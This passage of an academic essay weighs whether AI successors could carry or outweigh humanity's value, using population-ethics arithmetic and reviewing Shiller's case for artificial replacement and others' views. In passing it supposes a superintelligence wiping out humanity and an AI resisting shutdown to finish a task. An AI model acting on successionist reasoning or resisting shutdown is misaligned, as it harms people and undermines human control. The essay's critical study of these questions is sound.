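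Finneron-Burns's worry about the benefits is harder to dismiss than this reply suggests. A soldier who died in 1944 so that his children could live in freedom may already have got what he died for. If each additional good generation makes his death more worthwhile, the duty has no natural end. Presumably it weakens with time, since Michael would have little to complain about if Jeff took up drinking at 90. Many people in the past also made sacrifices for a family, a faith or a country and never thought about the future of humanity.

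AI successors might be able to honour those sacrifices. Kaczmarek and Beard say that people who leave unfinished business expect others to respond to moral reasons, not to carry out their particular wishes. On that view, it doesn't matter that the soldier never imagined a conscious machine. If what he died for made good lives possible, and machines lived them, his death could be more worthwhile. The machines could also be grateful to Petrov, since a nuclear war might have prevented their existence too.

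It may still matter whether successors inherit a benefit or take it away from the people it was meant for. If Jeff stopped drinking, lived to 80 and left his organs to a stranger, Michael's gift would have done more good than he expected. If Jeff gave up his new liver in the first month so that a more deserving patient could have it, Michael might reasonably feel that Jeff had missed the point. Kaczmarek and Beard also hold that a benefactor can't oblige anyone to make a greater sacrifice than the benefactor made. So the dead could not demand that humanity give way to machines, even if the machines would make better use of the inheritance.

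### Finishing what people started

Knutzen is sceptical of obligations to the past, but he thinks humanity's incomplete projects give a separate reason to go on. He starts from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's 1978 remark that it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, partly because some of its long-term endeavours were not complete. Bennett regarded this as a personal preference, but Knutzen tries to show that it is a reason others should accept.

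Knutzen distinguishes projects that have a goal from projects that just go on. The goal of science is a systematic understanding of nature, so people can get closer to completing the project. Art has no such goal. After visiting the Lascaux cave paintings, Picasso reportedly said, "We have learned nothing in twelve thousand years." Knutzen says that science has *progress-value*, the value of completing a worthwhile project or coming closer to completing it. Finishing a project is worthwhile only if its goal is. Other things have *perpetuation-value*, the value of keeping something good going.

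Knutzen compares science to a relay race that lasts for several lifetimes, in which the early runners share in the win even though they never see the finish. He thinks such an achievement would matter even if it made nobody better off. He considers the objection that scientific progress without any gain in welfare may be pointless, just as it would be pointless for people to arrange a chain of lights in a pattern that is beautiful from space if nobody would ever see it from there and nobody enjoyed taking part. He answers that science aims at something worth having and that taking part in it can give meaning to people's lives.

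Knutzen writes that "future human beings" would carry the baton, but his argument gives little reason to restrict that role to them. He says that the value doesn't depend on which people do the work, and he doesn't assume that humanity has any value beyond that of individual human beings. Finneron-Burns reports that Bruce Tonn, who also writes of unfinished business, is willing to give artificial life the same moral consideration as future people. AI that started from human physics and completed it would have continued humanity's work. The humanoids of Arcturus V would not have done so, even if they reached the same theory, because theirs would have been a separate project.

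On Knutzen's account, the purpose of science is to understand nature, so it may not matter whether humans finish the work. An objector could reply that a relay team can't win by putting its last runner on a motorcycle, but races have that rule because their purpose is to test runners. The example of the lights suggests a better restriction, that the successors must have experiences. If machines without experiences completed physics after the last person had died, there might be a correct theory in storage but nobody who understood it.

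Knutzen accepts that if humanity ever completed all its worthwhile projects, unfinished business would no longer count against extinction. This reason for human survival would also disappear if AI completed the projects while people were still alive, which is awkward for anyone who hopes it will protect humanity. People would then have to appeal to things that have perpetuation-value, such as friendship, art and bringing up children.

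### Mind children

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that intelligent machines would become our descendants and that we could be proud of them. He expected humans to enjoy the machines' help for a time and then, like aged parents, "silently fade away". He thought little need be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us. He also stressed how much people already pass on through culture rather than genes.

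Adoption makes the comparison more plausible. Adoptive parents have as much reason to love and provide for their children as other parents do, and they aren't settling for a substitute. If kinship doesn't require shared genes, an AI's lack of them doesn't rule it out as kin.

But adopted children become part of a family because their parents look after them for years and they grow up with the family's habits, quarrels and jokes, not just because they learn about it. A conscious AI that had grown up with people in this way, and cared about them, might well be their kin. An AI that had only learned from an enormous amount of human writing would be more like a stranger who knew a lot about them.

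The machines also might be built by a few companies rather than adopted by humanity as a whole, so everyone else would become their relatives without having agreed to it. This is a weaker objection than it seems, because parents don't need their relatives' permission to adopt a child, and the child still joins the family. But AI successors might displace people from their homes, which an adopted child doesn't usually do to the rest of the family.

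Moravec's comparison supports welcoming AI into the family better than it supports letting AI replace the family's other members. A couple who adopt a daughter have no less reason to care about their son. Parents accept that their children will outlive them because parents grow old and die anyway, but humanity doesn't age in that sense. Lenman, quoted by Handfield, says that the tragedy of dying young has no obvious equivalent for a species. If so, humanity also can't have the consolation of dying old with its children grown up.

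Kinship would not make every succession welcome. A son who murders his parents for their house is still their son, and the AI of scenario (d) could be humanity's child in the same sense. The comparison with a child works best for the painless extinction, in which the last people have no children. They could leave everything to machines they had brought up, as a childless couple might leave their house to an adopted daughter, and the machines would displace no one.

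## How population ethics compares a human future with a successor future

The last people in the painless extinction never have to choose between grandchildren and machines. If they could have either, loyalty, gratitude and unfinished work would give them reasons that an outsider with no stake would not share. The outsider would ask which future was better. Population ethics offers several ways to answer that question, and most begin by assigning a number to how well each life goes.

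### A worked example

Suppose a life with welfare above 0 is worth living and a life with welfare below 0 is worse than no life at all. In the human future, 10 billion more people live at welfare 50. In the successor future, 100 billion conscious AIs live at welfare 60. If humanity dies out and nothing follows, the outcome scores 0 because there is no further welfare to count. These invented figures illustrate how the theories differ, though nobody knows how to measure the welfare of people and AIs on one scale.

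For *n* lives with welfare levels *w*₁, *w*₂, … *w*ₙ, three of the best-known theories value a future as follows:

- **Total view:** *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ
- **Average view:** (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ) / *n*
- **Critical-level view:** (*w*₁ − *c*) + (*w*₂ − *c*) + … + (*w*ₙ − *c*)

Here *c* is the critical level. Adding a life makes the world better only if the life's welfare exceeds *c*, which is 70 in the table.

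| Theory | Human future | Successor future | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 500 billion | 6,000 billion | Successor |
| Average view | 50 | 60 | Successor |
| Critical-level view, *c* = 70 | −200 billion | −1,000 billion | Human |

On the total view, the successor future is twelve times as good, mostly because there are so many successors. If the 100 billion AIs lived no better than people, they would have 5,000 billion units of welfare in total, whereas 10 billion AIs at welfare 60 would have only 600 billion. Giving extra weight to the worse off doesn't change the ranking. One version, *prioritarianism*, adds up a function of each person's welfare that rises ever more slowly. If that function is the square root, the human future scores about 71 billion and the successor future about 775 billion.

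The critical-level view prefers the human future to the successor future, but it ranks both below extinction. In this example, no critical level makes the human future better than both the successor future and extinction. If *c* is below 50, both futures are better than extinction, and the successor future is the better of the two. If *c* is between 50 and 60, only the successor future is better than extinction. The human future ranks above the successor future only once *c* passes about 61, and by then both are worse than extinction.

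People adopt a critical level mainly to avoid what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. On the total view, for any population with excellent lives, there is a better one with vastly more lives that are barely worth living. A positive critical level avoids this by counting lives below it as losses. But with *c* at 70, adding one person who lives in agony at −500 lowers the total value by 570 units, while adding 100 people with pleasant lives at 60 lowers it by 1,000, so adding the person in agony counts as the better choice. Fanciullo mentions "sadistic conclusions" of this kind as a reason to reject such views.

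A modest critical level matters more if the successors' lives are short. The economist Robin Hanson has described an economy run by uploads who copy themselves for a single task, with each copy ending after minutes or hours, when its task is done. Mogensen points out that such lives would fall below any critical level high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose 6,000 billion copies have one unit of welfare each. The total is the same as before, but with *c* at only 5, their future is worth −24,000 billion and the human future is worth 450 billion. Here the theory does rank the human future above both the successor future and extinction, but only if each copy is a separate person. If a copy is more like part of the life of the upload it came from, the short lives may add up to long ones.

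The table averages only future lives, but strictly the average view covers everyone who ever lives anywhere. Mogensen reports a result by Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas that when the population nobody can affect is large enough, the average view behaves roughly like a critical-level view with *c* set at that population's average welfare. Suppose 1,000 billion aliens live at welfare 70. The human future would lower the average for the whole universe to 69.8 and the successor future would lower it to 69.1, so the human future would be better than the successor future, and extinction would be better than either. It is hard to believe that the case for having children depends on the welfare of beings on other planets. If the background average were negative, as it might be if most wild animals have had miserable lives, then adding lives that were not worth living could count as an improvement.

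These sums leave out the other animals in each future. If the 10 billion people also kept 100 billion farmed animals at welfare −6, the human total would fall to −100 billion, which is worse than extinction, while the machines would not need meat. Leaving animals out therefore favors humanity, and the human future still scores far below the machine future on the total view.

### A term for humanity's final value

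These sums leave out the value of humanity itself. Let *S* be humanity's final value, in the same units as welfare. Adding *S* to the total view makes the human future worth 500 billion + *S*. For the human future to be better, *S* must exceed 5,500 billion, which is eleven times the welfare of everyone in that future.

*S* favors the human future only if the successors lack it. If conscious successors have the same value for the same reason, it cancels out in the comparison. Anyone who relies on *S* to rank the human future higher therefore needs both a very large final value and an argument that it doesn't transfer to the successors.

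If *S* is more than 5,500 billion and applies whatever people's lives are like, it can make a terrible human future much better than extinction. Suppose all ten billion people live at −500, in constant torment. Their total welfare is −5,000 billion, and adding *S* makes that future worth more than 500 billion. Hardly anyone would accept that it is much better than extinction just because the people in it are human.

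### Fanciullo's series of outcomes

Fanciullo bases an argument on conflicts of this kind. He calls any view that includes something like *S* an *additional value view*, and he applies the term to the views of Frick, Scheffler, and Kaczmarek and Beard. He prefers the *welfare aggregation view*, on which the value of humanity's future is just the welfare of the people in it. He compares extinction with three other outcomes. His populations continue indefinitely, but using 10 billion lives makes the arithmetic easier.

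| Outcome | Future lives | Total welfare of 10 billion lives |
|---|---|---|
| A | All miserable (−500) | −5,000 billion |
| B | None, because humanity is extinct | 0 |
| C | All barely not worth living (−1) | −10 billion |
| D | All barely worth living (1) | 10 billion |

Fanciullo expects his opponents to agree that A and C are worse than extinction and that D is better. He then moves from D to C by making lives slightly worse, one at a time, so that each goes from barely worth living to barely not worth living. Halfway through, the good and bad lives balance exactly. A defender of additional value should say that this outcome is still better than extinction, because humanity adds value of its own. One more change brings total welfare to −2, and the defender then has to say whether humanity's survival is still better than extinction.

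If the answer is no, Fanciullo says, humanity's final value amounts to no more than the difference between a life barely worth living and one barely not worth living. If the answer is yes, there must be some later point before C at which survival stops being better, and he sees no principled way to say where. A defender might answer that the two outcomes are *imprecisely equal*, Parfit's term for cases like whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. Neither was greater, but they weren't exactly equal either, since one more paper by Einstein would not have put him ahead. Fanciullo replies that the same problem recurs, because there must then be a first outcome that is definitely worse than extinction. The only natural candidate is C, where no good lives remain, but he thinks a single life barely worth living among billions of bad ones shouldn't make so much difference.

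The first part of this argument proves less than he thinks, because a value that exists only under some condition can still be large. Suppose *S* exists only when total welfare is at least zero. If the only alternative is extinction, *S* is indeed just a tiebreaker, because a future of good lives would be better than extinction even without *S*. But in a choice between people and successors, *S* could be worth 6,000 billion, which would decide the choice.

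A conditional *S* has a different fault, because it drops sharply when total welfare falls below zero. When one more life tips the total below zero, the world loses 2 units of welfare and 6,000 billion units of final value. One repair is to let *S* grow as people's lives improve, which also fits Frick's wish for humanity to flourish. If *S* rises in proportion to average welfare, from 0 at an average of 0 to 5,500 billion at an average of 50, the drop disappears and the human future equals the successor future in value. But with 10 billion people, each extra unit of average welfare then adds 10 billion units of welfare and 110 billion to *S*. This is the same as counting each person's welfare twelve times, and Singer would call that extra weight for humans speciesism. A curve that rose quickly and then levelled off would avoid the exact equivalence, but someone would have to decide where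 it should level off, and Fanciullo says that sort of question has no principled answer.

Fanciullo is right that additional value views have no principled way to weigh humanity's value against welfare, but the same is true of most pairs of values. Nobody can derive from first principles how much privacy is worth a given gain in safety, and people don't conclude that one of the two is worthless. The welfare aggregation view has the same problem, since someone has to decide how many headaches cancel out a holiday, and where exactly a life stops being worth living, before adding up welfare. Fanciullo accepts that there may be facts about the weight of humanity's value that we can't discover, and that he hasn't shown additional value views to be false.

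The size of the gap is harder to explain away than the vagueness. To make C worse than extinction, an unconditional *S* has to be below 10 billion. To beat the successors, it has to be above 5,500 billion. A defender can leave *S* imprecise, but no reasonable imprecision covers both. (If C contained far more people it would be bad enough to outweigh a larger *S*, but there would presumably be more successors as well.)

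### Neutrality and greediness

Anyone who accepts the intuition of neutrality will object that *S* doesn't have to outweigh 6,000 billion units of welfare because, on that view, creating 100 billion happy machines doesn't make the world better.

The philosopher John Broome has raised a difficulty for neutrality. Each outcome can be written as a pair of numbers, first Ana's lifetime welfare and then Ben's, with a dash if Ben never exists. If "neutral" meant "exactly as good", then (5, 5) and (5, 6) would both be exactly as good as (5, –), and so as good as each other. But (5, 6) is plainly better than (5, 5). So neutrality has to mean that the world with Ben is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the world without him.

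Now compare three outcomes, which Mogensen uses to set out the next step:

- *X* = (5, –)
- *Y* = (5, 1)
- *Z* = (4, 4)

*Z* is better than *Y*, because the same two people exist, they have more welfare in total, and they share it equally. By neutrality, *Y* is not worse than *X*. So *Z* is not worse than *X* either, since if *X* were better than *Z*, it would also be better than *Y*. Yet moving from *X* to *Z* makes Ana worse off, which is bad, and adds Ben, which is supposed to be neutral. Adding Ben has therefore offset Ana's loss. Broome calls neutrality that can offset bad things in this way "greedy", and he concludes that neutrality is false.

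Frick keeps neutrality and gives up what he calls the decomposition principle, the assumption that a bad thing and a neutral thing must add up to something bad. This is reasonable if neutrality seems more certain than the principle. In later work, he instead proposes that which of two outcomes is better can depend on what other outcomes are available. On this view, *Y* is worse than *X* when *Z* is also possible, because choosing *Y* would then be unjust to Ben, who could have had 4. Mogensen doubts that this helps, since the three outcomes might come about naturally, without anyone choosing among them or treating Ben unjustly.

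Neutrality can also be greedy in the other direction, by cancelling out benefits. The outcomes (5, –), (6, 1) and (5, 5) show how. The third is better than the second but, by neutrality, not better than the first, so the second can't be better than the first. Moving from the first to the second therefore doesn't make the world better, even though Ana gains a unit and Ben gets a life worth living. Mogensen warns that neutrality might cancel out the value of humanity's survival in the same way, even if all future lives are well worth living.

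His worry becomes more definite if we replace Ana's gain with *S*. Suppose that *S* is worth 100 billion and that 10 billion future people would each have a welfare of 50, for a total of 600 billion. In a second future, the same people each have a welfare of 70 but humanity's final value is gone, perhaps because they live in Frick's disconnected generations, so the total is 700 billion. Because both futures contain the same people, we can compare their totals without violating neutrality, and the second future is better. But the second future adds only happy people, so by neutrality it is not better than extinction. The first future is worse than the second, so it is not better than extinction either. A larger *S* would not avoid this conclusion, because the people in the second future could be happier still.

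A defender of Frick could avoid this problem by denying that welfare can ever make up for the loss of humanity's final value, or by ranking outcomes differently depending on which other outcomes are possible. Both replies have drawbacks. If neither works, accepting neutrality removes the successors' advantage in welfare, but it also means that *S* no longer makes survival better than extinction.

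Neutrality may not remove the advantage completely. Many people who accept it still think that a couple who will have one of two possible children should, other things being equal, have the one whose life would go better. By the same reasoning, if the world will contain someone after the last generation, the successors' 60 seems to give some reason to prefer them to people at 50, however many there would be of each.

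### Excellence and whether it is relative to a species

Some theories of value give weight to things other than welfare. Parfit borrowed the name "ideal goods" for the sciences, the arts and moral progress. He wrote that the highest achievements of these kinds would matter most, and that they would come in future centuries. Theories that value excellence for its own sake are forms of *perfectionism*. If only the highest achievements count, the better future is the one with the better physics or string quartets, whether it contains 10 billion people or 100 billion machines.

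The philosopher Thomas Hurka, who has developed perfectionism in most detail, thinks some form of averaging suits perfectionism better. Mogensen illustrates why with Francis Ford Coppola's career. If Coppola had given up directing for winemaking in 1980, after the first two *Godfather* films, *The Conversation* and *Apocalypse Now*, his career might have been a greater achievement, although his later films were respectable. On an averaging theory, a successor future is no better for having a huge population, and mediocre work makes it worse.

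Hurka also considers a principle that gives the most value to the first ascent of a mountain or the first proof of a theorem, and less and less to repetitions, tending to zero. A billion copies of an AI proving the same theorem would then have little more value than one. But if AI achieved most things first, humans would be left with repetitions, and a long human future alongside AI might contain little excellence of much value.

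It is harder to decide whose standards of excellence apply. Hurka's "narrow" perfectionism defines excellence as the full development of the capacities essential to *human* nature. Suppose that people achieve 90 per cent of what human beings are capable of, while AI successors achieve only 40 per cent of what their own nature allows but produce far better mathematics and music. The human future is more excellent if each kind is judged by its own potential, but the successor future is more excellent if a single standard applies to both.

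Judging each kind by its own potential has the unattractive consequence that a perfectionist can't regret humanity's decline into a simpler species. Mogensen recalls the Eloi, the small, simple descendants of humanity in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, who have evolved to live without effort or thought. They don't fall short of their nature, because it no longer includes the capacities they lack. The same is true of the grazers in scenario (a) and of a spider that spins a perfect web. But perfectionism should count the loss of science and art as regrettable. A single standard for all kinds handles this case better, and it allows the ideal goods to transfer to the cultural heirs in scenario (c).

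If an achievement is worth more when it is difficult for the achiever, machines that found everything easy might produce wonderful results but achieve little. A runner's time, for example, is impressive because of the limits of human legs, and a car that beats it is not impressive in the same way. But machines can also set themselves hard tasks. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, cite an account by Hurka and John Tasioulas on which the best achievements come from carrying out elaborate plans made up of smaller plans. They imagine "super-achievers" who do this on a scale no person could, without getting tired or distracted. On that account, successors could surpass humans even if achievements must be difficult to have much value.

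### Diversity, replacement and coexistence

A world could have both people and machines, though the example so far has offered a choice between them. Bradley's idea that each species adds to the world's variety gives a reason to prefer a world with both, if variety is good in itself. In *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, Baum and Owe (2024) use three thought experiments to test whether variety is good in itself.

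In the first thought experiment, the universe is about to be destroyed, and people can save only what fits in a small space capsule. Baum and Owe would rather send a cup, a ball and a shoe than three cups, although nobody will ever see them. They suspect they may care about these objects only as the last relics of civilisation, so they replace them with a "blargh", a "criftula" and a "dombit", three unknown kinds of thing that can exist only inside the capsule, and let a random process fill it. They still hope for one of each. This is meant to isolate the value of diversity, but someone who doesn't know which of the three things is any good would also be wise to hope for one of each, just as a person who can't read a menu might order several dishes. Another version avoids this problem by filling the capsule with people whose lives would go equally well whoever was on board. Baum and Owe prefer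 a more varied group there too.

Their second device is a box that makes whatever people put into it as diverse as possible, with no other effects. They lean towards thinking that more diversity is always better, though they also see the appeal of a moderate amount. They want variety in the overall pattern, not just in the items. Out of 100 things, they would choose 80 to 90 kinds in uneven numbers over 100 kinds with one of each. By that standard, a world of machines with a small human minority could be more diverse than a world of only machines or only people, without needing equal numbers of each.

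The third thought experiment is about how much diversity is worth. A genie offers to rearrange the whole cosmos in the best possible way. If welfare is all that matters, the best arrangement may be one perfectly happy pattern of atoms repeated everywhere. One of the two authors would accept that arrangement and use diversity only to break ties, while the other would give up a little welfare for diversity, but only a little.

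Even a small share of the world's resources could be enough to save humanity. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing those resources: everything goes to people, everything goes to AI that turns resources into welfare with superhuman efficiency, or 99.99 per cent goes to the AI and 0.01 per cent to people. For someone who accepts the total view, the split is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving everything to the AI. They think it may also be more than 90 per cent as good as giving everything to people from an ordinary human perspective, because AI could make the world so rich that 0.01 per cent of it would be a fortune.

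In the worked example, giving up 0.01 per cent of the successors' welfare means losing 0.6 billion units. If humanity could live well on the resources this freed, *S* would have to exceed only 0.6 billion to make coexistence better than replacement, about 9,000 times less than it needs to make a purely human future better. The welfare of the surviving people would lower this threshold further. So someone who thinks that humanity or diversity has only modest final value could still have a good reason to object to replacement. But someone who uses diversity only to break ties would have to choose replacement, because even a small loss of welfare means there is no tie.

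Equality might seem to count against coexistence. Mogensen discusses egalitarians who think it bad in itself when some are worse off than others through no fault of their own. If every machine has a welfare level of 60, adding people at 50 makes a perfectly equal world unequal. Few egalitarians would treat that as a reason for people not to exist, since they also care about other things, but on their view coexistence is worse in this respect. It may also be difficult to maintain. Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe a future that is good for both humans and machines than to find an arrangement that stops one from eventually trampling on the other.

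### The scale of digital populations

A hundred billion successors may be a low estimate. People take nine months to produce a baby and many years to raise it, whereas anyone with the hardware can copy a fully formed digital mind. Shulman and Bostrom expect such minds to become much cheaper to support than people. In one of their examples, the energy that supports a person for a month supports ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Digital minds could also think thousands of times faster than people, and so experience thousands of years in one calendar year. Engineers might design them to enjoy things without getting bored.

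The online critique *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate the claim that a single digital mind might gain more from resources than a person does with the claim that digital minds might outweigh people by sheer numbers. The distinction matters for the average view and most forms of perfectionism, which do not treat a larger population as better in itself. On the total view, the two claims have much the same effect, though it is easier to increase the number of digital minds than the amount each gains from resources.

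With *N* billion successors at welfare 60, the human future is better only if *S* exceeds (60*N* − 500) billion. The last column of the table shows the average welfare below which a future with 10 billion people would be worse than extinction, even with an unconditional *S* of that size.

| Successors | *S* must exceed | Human welfare at which extinction is as good |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 5,500 billion | −550 |
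| 10,000 billion | 599,500 billion | −59,950 |
| 1,000,000 billion | 59,999,500 billion | −5,999,950 |

Humanity's final value, *S*, shouldn't increase with the number of AI successors. If *S* is fixed, then on the total view the welfare of a large enough population of happy successors would outweigh it and so compensate for its loss. This is consistent with Shiller's argument, which appeals to welfare to support replacing us.

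One response is to rank humanity's final value above welfare altogether and compare welfare only to break ties. Mogensen describes a theory of welfare with this structure, in which each life gets one number for higher goods and another for lower pleasures, and no quantity of lower pleasures outweighs any amount of higher goods. If humanity's value had this priority, no number of happy machines could outweigh it. But no amount of human misery could outweigh it either, so even Fanciullo's outcome A would be better than extinction. It would also be wrong to cure every disease on Earth if the cure carried a one-in-a-trillion extra risk of ending humanity.

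Another way is to limit what large numbers can add. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) proposes a theory, developed with Tarsney, that is meant to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without equally bad results. The follow-up post *the saturation view some responses* explains that, on this theory, a life's value depends partly on how many similar lives already exist, so each near-duplicate adds less than the one before and their total value has a limit. In a simple version, the first life at welfare 60 might be worth 60, a near-duplicate 30, the next 15, and so on. The total would stay below 120 however many copies were made, and *S* could easily exceed that.

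This removes the advantage of mass-producing copies, but not of large populations in general. Shulman and Bostrom note that some digital minds could differ from each other more than a person differs from a cat. A million billion successors this varied might keep adding value long after a million billion copies had stopped. Human lives are fairly alike by comparison, so they might reach their limit sooner.

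Neutrality offers a simpler way to ignore the numbers, because it holds that the happiness of possible successors gives nobody a reason to create them. The drawback for humanity is that neutrality applies only while the successors don't exist. Once 100 billion conscious machines are running, they are part of the population, and their interests count even for someone who saw no reason to build them.

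## Arguments for and against AI succession

AI successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to take humanity's place. Its defenders need to explain what happens to humanity's final value. The value might transfer to AI, AI might compensate for its loss, or humanity might never have had any value beyond that of people's lives. Defenders have given all three answers, sometimes within a single argument.

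### Shiller's argument for replacement

Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that humanity should bring about its own extinction so that Earth's resources can support artificial beings with better lives. He does not propose killing or forcing anyone. People would have fewer children, or none, and the last humans would have machines for company. His argument runs as follows:

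1. People will be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, love and artistic insight.
2. They will find it comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, ageing and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. When people can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
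4. Resources are limited, and artificial beings would turn them into good lives more efficiently than humans do.
5. Once people can build such beings, they should therefore let humanity die out and leave the resources to its replacements.

Shiller calls the third step the Future Beneficence Principle. Most people think it is wrong to gain a little now by doing far more damage to future generations, as when we heat the climate for profit. But heavy emissions also affect who meets whom and which children are born, so many of the people who suffer from them would otherwise never have existed. Shiller infers that the wrong must lie in choosing a future with less wellbeing over one with more, not in making particular people worse off. He sees no good way to condemn that choice without recommending the opposite one. He adds that almost every large policy has some bad distant effects, so hardly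 anything would be permissible if those counted and the good effects didn't.

This is a good reason to give benefits to future generations some weight, though perhaps not as much as harms. The condition that succession do little harm to existing people is harder for Shiller to meet. He thinks the last humans need not feel lonely or desperate, but on Handfield's model, ending the human line could harm people without upsetting them, unless the machines continued people's projects. Shiller requires only that the machines live well.

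He considers the objection that struggle and imperfection make lives better. He replies that designers could give artificial beings whatever amount of difficulty is best for them, whereas evolution is unlikely to have given us the right amount. He adds that parents don't teach their children to mismanage money so that solvency will mean more to them later. He answers the suggestion that people could improve themselves instead by saying that human bodies are hard to repair and expensive to feed.

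One objection to AI succession is that humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and giant pandas do. Of the objections, this comes closest to an appeal to the value of a species. Shiller replies that engineers could make artificial beings more varied than people are, and that a machine population might leave more of the Earth to nature. He also says it may be unfair to create beings with worse lives for the sake of diversity. He allows that "a token number" of humans could live on in small communities, since any value in preserving a species probably doesn't depend on having many members.

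These last two replies don't fit together, because the humans in the small communities would be beings with worse lives, kept for the sake of diversity. Allowing a token number of humans also concedes more than Shiller suggests. If a few thousand people would preserve whatever value the species has, with almost no sacrifice, then his argument supports keeping them instead of extinction. Whether a few thousand would be enough depends on what gives the species its value. They could continue the human lineage but not most human languages, sciences and arts.

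Shiller argues mainly that the wellbeing of the artificial beings would outweigh what the world loses. He also cites Lenman's claim that the end of humanity is not bad in itself, which would leave nothing to compensate for. He asks what could be valuable in people that artificial beings could not have, and the only obvious candidate he finds is naturalness, which he dismisses as ad hoc. History is a better candidate, since even an artificial thing like a cathedral has a past that no replica shares.

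### Successors as insurance

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, want artificial successors only if people can't save themselves, for example when a hostile climate or an incurable virus threatens extinction slowly enough for people to prepare. They start from the premise that humanity as a whole has final value because people are sentient, conscious and rational. They add that if extinction would destroy something valuable, people should try to rescue at least part of it, and that machines could carry part of it.

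Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a robot studies a sick girl so that it can take her place if she dies. Some successors would learn one person's memories, habits and tastes from stories, pictures and observation, without a brain scan. Others might combine traits typical of many people. A machine-learning system would decide whom to copy and which traits to include, because Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that the world's governments and voters could agree.

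Lavazza and Vilaça think robots would preserve some of humanity's value by behaving morally and advancing knowledge. They suggest that this value would be of a new kind, more than instrumental but less than that of a sentient being. This is an argument from transfer, but the transfer would be incomplete because the robots probably wouldn't be conscious. The robots might also restart biological life and eventually produce beings much like people.

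Lavazza and Vilaça ground humanity's value in sentience, consciousness and rationality, so robots with only rationality would keep a fairly small part of it. The robots' power to restart life is an instrumental value, as Lavazza and Vilaça acknowledge. The resulting beings might have every capacity on Frick's list, but like a revived mammoth, they would come after a break in the lineage.

The selection system is also less neutral than it sounds, because whoever tells it what a good successor is will have already answered the question it was meant to answer. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest training it to favour prosocial attitudes and non-violence, yet they wonder whether a population of kind, submissive Klaras would flourish. Nobody would be left to change the choice if it turned out badly.

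They even suggest that a superintelligence that wiped out humanity might be a successor of sorts, since people would have made and educated it. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother but had both good and bad descendants. In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler (2024) doubts that such an AI would have the qualities they want. In the usual disaster scenarios, a powerful and probably unconscious system pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, for example by giving everyone cancer to speed up the search for a cure. Its makers would have designed it to be a useful tool, not to have value of its own.

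AI systems are made as tools, which is a reason to doubt that they would have final value, but not a conclusive one. Evolution didn't shape people to have final value either. It favoured whatever helped their ancestors reproduce, and the capacities for music and moral argument arose as side effects. AI systems might acquire such capacities in the same way, though it would be foolish to count on it.

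Erler also doubts that unconscious successors would be worth much. He asks how many of us would want extra years of life completely unaware, like a sleepwalker, even if we spent them finishing an ambitious novel that nobody would consciously read. He then imagines a world of programs like AlphaZero, which taught itself to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, making progress in science and culture with no one to notice. The sleepwalker example shows that such a life would be poor *for* the person living it, but it doesn't show that the novel would be worthless. The second example is more relevant, and many people will share Erler's doubt.

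He finds the proposal more promising as an argument for building conscious AI. If people could also survive as machines, humanity might disappear without any individual disappearing, which he calls a "benign" form of extinction. He also objects on practical grounds that an AI strong enough to protect the robots from a hostile superintelligence could presumably have protected people as well.

Even if AI successors would work as insurance against human extinction, the argument for them is limited, because Lavazza and Vilaça compare a world of successors only with one in which humanity has died out and nothing has followed. A person can want successors if humanity is going to die out anyway and still think it would be a terrible mistake to replace people who could have carried on.

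### Artificial life, artificial species and artificial ecosystems

If unconscious machines had final value, they might have it for the same reasons that environmental ethicists give for the final value of plants, species and forests. Owe and colleagues consider whether each of these reasons could apply to something artificial.

Some environmental ethicists value living things for their *conation*, an innate inclination to continue existing and to develop, which a plant has without feeling anything. Owe and colleagues observe that if conation gives life its value, it may not matter that somebody made the organism. But if life is valuable only when it is wild and free from human interference, artificial life has no such value. Programmers have already made computational "lifeforms" that behave in ways comparable to natural ones, but Owe and colleagues leave it to later research to determine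 whether any of them has conation. An AI that resisted being switched off might seem to have it, though it is hard to say whether the resistance should count if its only purpose was to finish a task.

People have created species before. Owe and colleagues cite research that traces at least six crop species, a mosquito and a damselfly to human activity. An artificial origin therefore doesn't prevent a population from being a species, though the species may lack the long evolutionary history that Rolston admires. Some writers look forward to "a new Cambrian", a burst of new forms like the one that filled the seas with animals over 500 million years ago. Critics call this hubris and say it devalues existing species. Others think the motives behind a species' creation matter most. On that view, a line of AI that people created out of care might be better than an identical line that a company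 created to beat a competitor, but it is more natural to say that the motives affect our opinion of the makers.

An AI population might have a lineage in Hull's sense, since later systems could inherit their features from earlier ones. But that lineage would be separate from ours, like the Arcturans', so any value it had could at most compensate for the loss of the human lineage.

Many ecocentrists care most about ecosystems that people have left unaltered, so they would find little to value in a network of data centres. But Owe and colleagues point out that others, including Indigenous thinkers who combine animism with technology, value the natural and artificial members of a community together.

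They also discuss theories on which nearly everything has final value, and propose calling these theories *omnism*. Luciano Floridi, for example, ties value to information, which everything contains, and Freya Mathews ties it to complexity and connection. On either theory, a machine civilisation would have value for the same reason as humanity, and probably more of it. Omnism is the easiest way to argue that humanity's value could transfer to machines, but it makes that conclusion less interesting. On Floridi's theory even a landfill has value, because it contains a great deal of information, and that isn't the kind of value people hope to preserve when they want humanity to survive.

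Owe and colleagues find that philosophers have written at length about the value of life, wellbeing, species, ecosystems and diversity in nature, but hardly at all about their value in artefacts. The researchers knew of no argument that a diversity of AIs would be valuable for its own sake. Environmental ethics therefore shows what an argument for the final value of AI would have to establish, but doesn't supply one. People who call AI "digital life" or "a new species" sometimes write as if those labels were enough to establish that it has final value.

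### Three views of extinction by AI

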